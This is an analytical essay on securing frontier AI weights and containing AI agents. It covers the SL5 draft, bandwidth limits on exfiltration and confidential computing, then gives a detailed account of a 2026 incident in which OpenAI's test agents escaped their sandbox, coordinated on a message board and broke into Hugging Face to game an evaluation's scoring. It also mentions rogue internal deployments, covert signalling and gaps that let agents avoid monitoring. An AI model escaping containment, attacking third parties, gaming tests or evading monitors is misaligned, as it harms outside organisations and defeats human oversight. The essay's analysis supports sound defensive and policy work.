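Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights fill 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them out in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

A thief who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size without ruining the model needs 46 days instead of 185. If the lab keeps copies in four enclaves with separate limits, and he has broken into all of them, he can take a different quarter of the compressed weights from each and finish in 12 days. But using the whole connection will crowd out the lab's own traffic, and somebody should notice. If he keeps to a tenth of it, stealing the uncompressed weights takes about five years.

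The same limit applies to the lab's own work. A token takes up about four bytes as plain text, so 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for the output of about 600 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. To send everything that 60,000 such agents wrote out of the enclave, a lab would need a connection about a hundred times faster, which could also carry the weights out in less than two days.

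This helps explain a heated disagreement among RAND's experts in 2024. Some considered limits on output extremely useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Either side could be right, depending on how much the lab has to send out compared with the size of the model. Thiergart and colleagues say their limit assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs. They suggest keeping the outputs small, for example by sending the model's answer without its reasoning, or by sending a short plan for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out. They have not chosen a figure for the limit.

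Training is harder to fit within the limit. Labs may want to spread one training run over several data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data during the run. Under the draft, any data above the limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

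The limit also doesn't protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that somebody can pass on some of a lab's methods in a brief conversation. A 3,000-word description of a new training technique would get through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about a seventh of a second. A thief with only the description would still have to pay for the training, but a rival state may well be able to afford it.

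### Rogue models under the draft

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the data center. They say the defences against such a model overlap substantially with those against states. Their first version includes no measures specific to misaligned models, but they expect later versions to include some.

The limit on outgoing data and the lack of an internet connection slow down a model trying to exfiltrate itself exactly as much as they slow down a spy. In its discussion of shielding, the draft does consider that an advanced model could perhaps send messages by varying the electromagnetic signals its hardware gives off. The shielded racks around the enclave's computers would block most of that signal.

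Defences that depend on judging people, such as interviewing former colleagues and checking criminal records, can't be applied to a model. Code review is a more serious problem, because the draft's main use case is a lab approaching fully automated AI research, in which models would write much of the code. A signature shows that code passed the lab's tests, but it gives less assurance if the model wrote the code and another copy of the model helped review it. People who have to approve hundreds of changes a day may also start approving nearly all of them, as users of Claude Code do.

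The draft also does little about a rogue deployment that stays inside. The wider network has to let models run experiments that no person has fully reviewed, because automated research would work that way. An agent that started unauthorised work there would send nothing out, so the limit would never apply. Confinement and narrow permissions would restrict what the agent could do, but the lab would still need software to monitor its agents and people to read the alerts. A lab could therefore meet every requirement in this version of the draft and still have the kind of rogue deployment that METR found plausible at four companies.

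### How secure the labs are now

The best recent judgment of the labs' security comes from a Financial Times report of December 2026. It cited two people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, though Reuters could not verify this. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

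Rosen now directs research at a policy institute, probably IAPS, whose *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* urges governments to act on the problem. She therefore has a position to defend, but the companies said little to contradict her. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more in defending against advanced state threats. OpenAI said that security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, some built with AI.

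Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, though admitting one is easier when all its competitors share it.

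SL3 seems achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, which RAND designed for a lab to put in place within six to 12 months. Two labs that are already close to SL3 could presumably finish sooner. They would still be two levels below what the Task Force considers necessary for a lab with automated researchers. OpenAI has said it expects to have such researchers by 2028.

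The labs' own models may also have made weights harder to protect. In the same week as the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other officials said in a joint statement that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. The SL5 draft relies on encryption for the links between buildings, the drives that carry weights and the signatures on code. If the discoveries affect any of the methods used for these, the lab will have to replace those methods, and chips with them built in may take the longest to replace.

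### Who would pay for SL5

The lab's customers are unlikely to pay, especially because the SL5 draft concerns models they may never use. Thiergart and colleagues expect a lab with automated researchers to earn a growing share of its money from what its models discover internally, and less from serving them to customers. That shift would make an isolated network easier to accept, because nobody outside would need to connect to it, but it would also remove any pressure customers could have put on the lab.

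Labs pay to keep their work from competitors. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, describes how OpenAI tightened its security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models by training on their answers. OpenAI moved much of its technology onto offline systems, installed fingerprint scanners, restricted who could learn about new algorithms and blocked all internet connections without specific approval. Several of these measures resemble parts of the SL5 draft, and OpenAI adopted them to protect its own business.

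*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) contends that such motives are too weak. It responds to people who favour light regulation because firms already want to avoid Chinese domination and technical disasters. Arnold argues that the labs still operate like commercial technology companies, and that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months. The essay is an opinion piece, but the reports from December 2026 support it so far. After at least two years of strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, the two labs had reached roughly the level of security needed to stop criminals.

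The price of SL5 includes more than buildings and security guards. In World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of the Financial Times report, security experts blame the present weakness on financial cost, the need to stay competitive and a lack of government involvement. Rosen says there that isolating systems and limiting employees' access would slow a lab down, at a real economic cost.

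If a hypothetical lab spends $10 billion a year on research and isolation makes that research 10% slower, the lab loses about $1 billion of research a year, on top of construction costs. Taking Gordon and Loeb's 37% as a rough guide, it would accept this only if it otherwise expected to lose at least $2.7 billion a year through theft. It would also need to trust that its competitors were slowing down, because a lab that isolates itself alone bears the whole delay, while everyone benefits from there being one less model for a hostile state to steal.

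IAPS argues that building security features into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and sometimes necessary. It notes that operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, and that these are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Many of the data centres that will hold the models of 2028 are therefore being built now, before their owners have decided whether they need SL5.

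Nonprofits and governments have paid for much of the planning. The SL5 Task Force is a project inside an American nonprofit. RAND funded the design in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) partly from its own income and partly from philanthropic gifts and grants. The design, for facilities that run finished models at SL5, divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with devices that let data flow in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

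RAND now says that such a facility can be built with proven technology, two years after calling SL5 impossible. This only partly reverses its earlier position, because the new design covers only inference (running a model after it has been trained) and requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Those conditions could suit an emergency service that needs one reliable model, but not a lab that changes its code every day. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the first buyer is likely to be a government. It asks interested parties to begin detailed design and prototypes, but funding for construction still has to be found.

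NIST has also started work with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines, and looks for threats that those guidelines miss. The work is needed because, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found, the security standards that data centres most commonly use were not designed for AI training. But the NIST draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the supply chain and the staff to later work, although a state could attack through any of them. Private companies would also be free to ignore the result.

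Companies had until 25 September 2026 to comment on the draft. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, advised them to make sure the draft left them enough flexibility in their technical and operational obligations. This is normal advice for a law firm to give clients, but it also shows that ordinary commercial interest pushes a security standard toward flexibility when the buyer would have to pay for protecting other people.

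Security staff from the labs have helped with the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief of information security and Anthropic's deputy chief, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement. Advising on a standard is much easier for a lab than following it. The Task Force expects that without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive too late. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it writes that labs seem likely to automate AI research before then.

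### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing, one component of these plans, already has paying customers outside the labs. It uses hardware to keep data isolated or encrypted while a computer works on it, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered it the right next step for protecting weights, though they agreed on little else at the higher security levels. In mid-2024, they did not think it was ready for everyday use.

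Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes, and the model runs on a cloud company's servers. The hospital can encrypt the notes in transit and in storage. But the server has to decrypt them to process them, and whoever controls its operating system can then read them in memory. The hospital therefore has to trust the cloud company and its administrators not to read the notes, and to keep out intruders who could.

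Confidential computing removes most of the need for that trust through isolation, encryption and attestation. To provide isolation, the chip sets aside a protected area of memory and blocks the rest of the machine from reading it. Even an administrator with full control of the operating system cannot read it. Encryption protects the notes everywhere else. They arrive encrypted, the chip decrypts them only inside the protected area, and it encrypts the summary before sending it out.

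The hospital uses attestation to verify that all this is happening on a machine it can't see. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip to identify it. When the machine starts, the chip records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with that key. The hospital's computer sends the notes only after checking that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the expected software. If somebody has changed the software to keep a copy, the fingerprint won't match and the notes won't be sent.

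A hospital pays for this to keep its patients' records from leaking, and a bank or a law firm might buy it for similar reasons. The startup Tinfoil sells access to AI models on such hardware, so that customers can verify that Tinfoil can't read what they send. Another startup, Lucid Computing, applies attestation to the chips themselves, to show where they are and how their owners use them. That interests companies that have to keep data in a particular country and governments that restrict chip exports. In this part of the market, people who sell to enterprises and people who work on containment already know each other. The chief executives of both startups contributed to the SL5 draft, as did two people from Irregular, which has also written a paper with Anthropic on confidential computing.

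### The same hardware for weights

The lab stores the model's weights in encrypted form and keeps the key. When a server in a data center needs to run the model, its chips attest to their identity and software, and the lab releases the key only if both are correct. A thief who copies the files from the server's disk gets encrypted data, and an intruder who takes over the operating system can't read the weights from the chip's memory.

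| | Hospital | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Patients' notes | Model weights |
| People it doesn't want to trust | The cloud company and the AI company | The data centre's operator, intruders and most of its own staff |
| What it checks before sending the secret | That nobody has changed the software to keep its notes | That nobody has changed the software to copy the weights out |
| Attacker with physical access to the chip | Can usually disregard this | Has to expect it at SL5 |

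Every improvement a chip maker sells to hospitals and banks thus also makes weights harder to steal, up to the last row of the table. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the commercial products are designed on the assumption that nobody will physically attack the hardware. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital, because a cloud company that opened its own machines to read patients' notes would risk its business for very little. But the weights of a frontier model could be worth a great deal to a state, which might bribe a technician to attach a probe to a chip or have somebody tamper with it in the factory. The SL5 draft therefore calls for chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response.

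The draft also criticises today's AI chips for relying on the host processor, the general-purpose chip that manages the server, for part of their security. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are made to run AI models, depend on a protected area in the host processor for memory isolation and code checks. An attacker who defeats the host's protection can then reach the model through it. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control its own memory, regardless of the host's instructions.

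Even a chip that runs only approved code can leak the weights, because an attacker who controls the host may be able to run approved operations in an unintended order. For example, one operation might load part of the weights and another might send the contents of memory to the user. Each is harmless in normal use, but together they copy the weights to the user. The draft mentions a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the chip also checks the order of operations and doesn't need to trust the host. Alternatively, a lab could merge operations into larger programs and verify that none of them leaks the weights, alone or in combination. The lab could do this without waiting for the chip maker, but it would make the software more complicated.

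The chip maker will have to solve the other problems, and it will need years of notice because security features have to be in a chip's design before production begins. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab can't influence the design after that. Privacy customers have given Nvidia a reason to build confidential computing, but they have no use for a chip that resists physical tampering by a foreign intelligence service, and would probably not pay extra for one. A startup that sells privacy has little reason to ask for such a chip, and much less influence than a lab. The labs and the cloud companies that serve them buy enormous numbers of these chips, which should give them some influence over the design if they ask early enough.

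The two kinds of customers also differ on who should see conversations with the model. A hospital would like nobody to see its conversations, but a lab that worries about misuse, or about what its model is doing, needs to see at least some of them. The lab could run its monitor inside the protected area and let only alerts out, and the hospital could use attestation to check that the monitor does nothing else. This would be useful to both, but it takes more work than keeping everyone out, which is what privacy customers now pay for.

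Confidential computing does not restrain the model it protects. A rogue model would still be approved software running on a genuine chip, so it would pass attestation. The hardware that stops an administrator from reading the weights could also stop them from seeing what the model does in memory. Unless the lab has also put a monitor inside the protected environment, the administrator would see only the model's outputs.

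## The break-in at Hugging Face and who responded to it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran this test on its own systems and under its own supervision, unlike the tests in Irregular's environments. The events of the next five months are therefore good evidence of how a lab responds when its containment visibly fails, and of how much of the repair it buys from other companies.

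### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained both on 8 July, as agents in OpenAI's training runs had in May, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

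The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents already had the right answer but believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scoring. The software did not check how they had found their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

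Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI staff connected it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Who bore the cost

The damage to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face's staff still had to work around the clock to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, with help from outside forensic specialists, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company also reported the attack to the police and other authorities.

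Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents, but it suffered much of the harm when OpenAI's decisions, which kept its tests running, turned out to be wrong. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of a shared service in its research systems. It repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again.

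Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet. Legal liability would make the company that chose the level of containment pay some of the cost. In November California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents, but OpenAI had to decide what to change long before a court could rule.

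A visible failure can lead a lab to spend more on prevention, even if nobody makes it pay for the damage, because the failure raises its estimate of how likely others are. As an invented example, suppose a lab is 90% confident that its agents have a 5% chance of breaking out in a given year, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 60%. Its overall estimate is 10.5%. After one breakout, that estimate should rise to about 36%. If the lab expects each breakout to cost it the same amount as before, the most it has reason to spend on prevention more than triples. This calculation still leaves out the victim's losses.

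A bank learns much less from the same break-in, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that a bank's agents usually run with, and few banks ask their agents to break into systems.

### Protections that OpenAI already had

OpenAI already had much of what it needed to stop the attack. Before July, it was monitoring the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but it did not monitor the evaluations involved in the incident. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour.

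The safeguards in OpenAI's products also did well in later experiments. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose safeguards failed, but they agree with Anthropic's finding that its customer safeguards would have stopped most of its models' break-ins.

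A startup would have struggled to sell OpenAI a solution to this problem. The lab already had a monitor but hadn't turned it on for these tests, and its staff had investigated alerts without stopping the agents. Fixing this required computing power and someone with the authority to halt an experiment.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. If a lab spent $3 billion a year (an invented figure) on running the models it monitors, monitoring would add about $600 million, more than the $508 million that Gartner expects all companies together to spend on AI application security in 2026. Almost none of that would count as a purchase from a security company.

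### Pauses and work by the labs themselves

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI had moved staff to security and alignment, and said the work had caused significant costs and delays.

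On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The new monitor identified the incident, according to OpenAI's account in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

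Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape. They found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it knew of no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a new approach in which the most capable models train offline.

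OpenAI also built Control Room, a system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The software that runs a model must get clearance from Control Room before it produces an answer, and Control Room blocks the answer if someone has stopped the job. If Control Room breaks down, research on the most capable models stops until it recovers. A faster off switch would have saved very little time in July, because the delay was mainly in noticing the problem. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alarm came eleven days later, on 19 July.

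Every job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the job is safe enough to run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI thinks these requirements slow releases but make it more confident about going ahead. Safety cases could create work for outsiders, since somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. If OpenAI's own staff approve them all, the lab is relying on its own judgment about when to stop, as it did on 27 June.

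Anthropic also did most of its work in-house. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from expanding the models' abilities to safety, compliance and monitoring. The company was transferring more than 100 others, at least twice as many people as Irregular employs.

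Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, so the transfers are weak evidence of how the Hugging Face break-in affected Anthropic's plans. They are better evidence that a lab wanting security engineers quickly takes them from its product teams, who already know its systems and have permission to work on them.

Anthropic is also gradually replacing third-party software components with its own. Some of the flaws the agents exploited at OpenAI were in an outside supplier's package manager. For a lab, a startup's security software is another third-party component, often with unusually broad access. A containment failure can therefore lead labs to spend more on security but make them warier of buying it from outside companies.

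### What OpenAI got from outsiders

OpenAI did bring in some outside help, on quite different terms.

| Work | Who did it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, monitoring and Control Room | OpenAI's staff, helped by its models | In-house |
| Checking OpenAI's account of the agents' actions on several networks | CrowdStrike | External adviser, presumably paid |
| Investigating the agents' behaviour in July | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research | Unpaid |
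| Assessments inside OpenAI, agreed in November | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Signed agreements |

The only commercial supplier OpenAI names in its account of the response is CrowdStrike, a large security company that was investigating break-ins long before AI agents became a concern. OpenAI used it to check findings and suggest improvements to technology and procedures. Hugging Face also bought forensic help. The clearest commercial demand the incident created was for break-in investigation, an established service that both companies needed within days.

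Before the incident, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* described work with expert red-teaming organisations, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Afterwards, OpenAI put more emphasis on using its own models for this testing, and said it expected models to do most security work soon. Outside testers may struggle to compete with a lab that has a better, unreleased model.

Investigators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI. They spent a total of six days at its offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the investigation mainly to the week of the attack.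 The investigators did not examine whether the planned repairs would work.

In a separate, closer review of OpenAI's defences, the two nonprofits reported several new weaknesses on 22 October. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review is a good argument for outside testing even when a lab has excellent engineers, because those engineers may share blind spots. But it does little for a startup's sales while nonprofits are willing to do the work for free.

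In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors to work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes this to political pressure and points to OpenAI's commitments under an accord with the White House. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI, but argues that the agreements fall short of its chief executive's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently.

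The agreement with Goodfire looks most like an opening for a commercial product. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. If OpenAI comes to rely on the platform, Goodfire will have an AI lab as a regular customer for something close to containment.

### Reactions among enterprise buyers

Security chiefs at ordinary companies paid attention. On 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted its part, the Cloud Security Alliance published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for companies that run AI agents. Hundreds of chief information security officers had reviewed it, though reviewing a document takes little time and doesn't commit them to buying anything. A month later, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) noted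 that OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

Hugging Face recommends that other companies have an open-weight AI model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an attack. This advice would lead them to buy tools for analysing attacks rather than containment. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the break-in with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the evidence was full of real attack commands. They used an open-weight model on their own machines instead, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face also improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

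More companies now have a direct reason to follow this advice, because OpenAI told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. These organisations can buy protection for their own networks, but that only limits the damage after a lab's agents have escaped. They could also put pressure on the labs, but most are probably too small to have much influence over OpenAI.

It is much harder to tell whether companies spent more because of the incident. In August, Gartner forecast that the market for securing AI would reach $2.8 billion in 2026, nearly 90% more than its figures imply for 2025. At that rate, sales would have grown by about 30% between July and December even without the break-in. The effect is even harder to isolate for a young company. Straiker says its annualised revenue rose more than fifteenfold in under a year, and a company growing at that pace triples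 its revenue every five months. Such a company could report rapid growth in the autumn even if the break-in brought it no new business.

The public figures are not enough to separate the incident's effect from this growth. Surveying the same security chiefs about their budgets in June and again in the autumn would help, as would comparing products. If the break-in changed what companies buy, spending on software that supervises agents should have sped up more than spending on tools that control what employees paste into chatbots, because the break-in gave companies no new reason to buy those tools. Gartner's annual totals are too coarse to test this.

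### Investors and new products

Investors remained interested in the companies whose containment had failed. Irregular was reportedly raising money in September at more than three times its earlier valuation, despite the incidents in its tests. On 19 November Anthropic, some of whose models had broken into other organisations' systems, raised $81.3 billion by going public in what UA.News calls the largest offering in history. Both deals still looked successful, though the companies might have been worth even more without the incidents.

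Funding rounds for agent-security startups are also poor evidence, even when their announcements mention rogue agents. Negotiations can take months, so a round announced in August may have begun well before July. Founders and reporters then attribute the round to whatever is in the news. Before the break-in, large security companies had spent more than $2 billion on AI security startups for their own commercial reasons.

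Some products that claim to control misbehaving agents were also available before the July attack, so they could not have been a response to it. Rein's platform for agents and Check Point's software for finding agents were both on the market by June 2026.

Elastic, which sells security software, later used the break-in as a reason to publish a post on detecting attacks by AI agents. The attack it describes includes stealing cloud credentials and moving from one machine to another. Security companies have for years sold software to detect human intruders doing the same things. That software may well catch agents too, but describing it differently would not add any protection.

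To check whether a product has really changed, a buyer could ask the vendor to run the June and December versions against the same recorded attack. The July break-in would be a demanding test because hundreds of agents divided the work. One found credentials, others reused them, and some gave up their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Software that evaluates each agent's actions separately might catch the worst actions and still miss that the agents were working together. A product improved in response to the break-in would connect different agents' actions, and its vendor should be able to show a case that the June version missed.

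## Startups founded to reduce catastrophic risk

Some people start AI security companies because they fear a catastrophe, such as a highly capable model escaping its developer's control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. They expect sales to ordinary companies to pay for work on these dangers, so that enterprise demand would support containment even though customers such as banks don't ask for it. If they are wrong, their companies may divert good researchers from these dangers to work on chatbots.

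### The case for selling safety

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes give the fullest version of the argument in an essay for BlueDot, which runs courses and an incubator for people who want to work on AI safety. Mawby is building such a company himself. They concede that markets price safety very badly, but they think nonprofits have problems too. A nonprofit can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and other researchers that its work matters, while a company has to persuade the people who would use the work and finds out quickly when they won't pay.

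Mawby and Landes also expect companies to raise far more money. They cite an estimate of about $190 billion in venture capital for AI in 2025. One startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, which is comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. In *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, similarly compared $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that the $67 billion already includes substantial work on security, monitoring and reliability, and Apart agreed. If that work made up only 1% of the $67 billion, it would come to $670 million, more than twice the safety funding Apart counted.

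Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, sees speed as a reason to raise money from investors. In *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026), he expects that automated safety research could make good use of $10 million to $100 million of computing power in 2026 or 2027. Grants could pay for this, but he guesses that venture capital would arrive sooner.

A product can also spread further than a research paper. An executive can buy a monitoring tool without understanding the research behind it or believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, because the purchase is an ordinary decision about cost and risk. Mawby and Landes add that governments can require a safeguard once companies can buy it.

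They compare AI to card payments to explain why outside companies should provide these safeguards. When a shopper taps a card, the request passes from the shop's terminal through a payment processor and a card network to the bank. A bank releases the money in every fraud, but nobody would leave all fraud prevention to the banks. Similarly, a prompt to an AI application passes through filters, routing software and monitoring before it reaches the lab's model, and each of these could catch an attack.

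The comparison works well for misuse through an application but badly for containment. A thief who copies weights from a data centre sends nothing through the application, and neither does a model that starts hidden copies of itself on the lab's machines.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, now runs the Safe AI Fund (SAIF), which invests in startups founded to reduce catastrophic risk. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he argues that safety makes money because it creates trust, as it did for air travel and cybersecurity. He puts the cybersecurity industry at $300 billion, well above the $213 billion that Gartner forecast for information security in 2025, though the two figures may cover different things. A bigger problem with his comparison is that airlines and companies with insecure networks suffer much of the damage from their own failures, whereas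 most of the loss from an escaped model could fall on third parties.

Ralston accepts this limit, writing that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to solve existential threats from misaligned systems, and he calls for public investment and international cooperation. This is a large concession, because he raises money on the opposite idea, and it implies that startups can play at most a supporting role in containment.

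### Drift, secrecy and faster deployment

The most common objection is that a startup will drift toward whatever sells, even if nobody there changes their mind about its purpose. Suppose an engineer can spend a month on one of two detectors. A detector for leaked passwords would bring in $2 million, because 1,000 companies would each pay $2,000 more for it. A detector for agents that sabotage their own monitor would bring in $500,000, because five labs would each pay $100,000 more. If a manager chooses the project that brings in more every month, the company will eventually work mainly on password security.

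Mawby and Landes admit that many startups will drift from their original missions, but they call this "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was poor. This is reasonable for some missions. If a founder builds a defence against an attack that never occurs, it is good that customers push her toward something else, whereas a researcher with a patient funder might never get that push.

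But a product may fail to sell either because it is useless or because the loss it prevents would fall mostly on people who are not customers. The buyer in Gordon and Loeb's model ignores both kinds of product because neither does much to reduce the buyer's own losses, so the founder can't tell from revenue which kind she has built. Mawby and Landes say that people at a failed company at least know it has failed, whereas research that nobody adopts fails without anyone noticing. A company whose password detector sells well could also fail at its original purpose without anyone noticing.

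Hobbhahn makes a more careful case, supporting such companies only if the product also makes much more capable systems safer, including systems that could run a research project that would take an expert six months. He thinks access controls meet this condition because they stop both malicious employees and misaligned models. If too little of the work carries over to more capable systems, he says, turning research into a product is a distraction. One reader suggested that founders should worry less about this, build whatever sells, and return a year later with the money and staff for a second, more relevant product. That could work, but the company would then have customers asking for improvements to the first product.

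Secrecy is a simpler problem. A company has a reason to keep its best methods from competitors, including those that also want to prevent a catastrophe. Mawby and Landes answer that companies sometimes give valuable things away, as Volvo did with its patent for the three-point seatbelt. They also say that the choice is often between secret research and no research, but acknowledge that this holds only if startups bring new people and money into the field. If a researcher would otherwise have published the same work at a nonprofit, secrecy keeps it from the public.

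Safety products may also speed up the deployment of AI. For example, a company might run only ten agents because it doesn't trust them enough to run more. If it buys a monitor that stops 80% of their harmful actions, it might feel confident enough to run 100. Each agent would then do a fifth as much harm, but with ten times as many agents, the total harm would double. The company would presumably think the extra work was worth the added harm. The lab that rents out the model would also earn more, which it could spend on developing a more capable one.

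Ralston sees faster adoption as one of the attractions, but a reader who was considering building monitors raised it with Hobbhahn as a worry. Apollo replied that monitors probably do make commercial agents more effective, but add little to the work of the hundreds of lab employees who advance the frontier full time. This is convincing for one startup but less so for the industry Ralston hopes to build, which would significantly affect the labs' revenue if it worked as he intends.

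### Signs that a company is drifting

Hobbhahn gives three examples of a company getting "pulled sideways". It might start by selling safety tests to labs and then sell them capability tests and training environments, which pay better. It might turn its safety monitors into tools for analysing what agents can do. Or it might find that the labs are too small a market and make products for enterprises without a good explanation of how they help with more capable systems.

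He also warns that founders can justify every one of these steps. The extra revenue could fund more safety research, and the team could learn to build better monitors in general by building them for ordinary failures. Both can be true, so a founder's explanation is weak evidence compared with changes in what the company does.

| What to check | Pull toward containment | Pull away from it |
|---|---|---|
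| Money | Enterprise sales pay for research on highly capable models | Enterprise sales pay for more enterprise sales |
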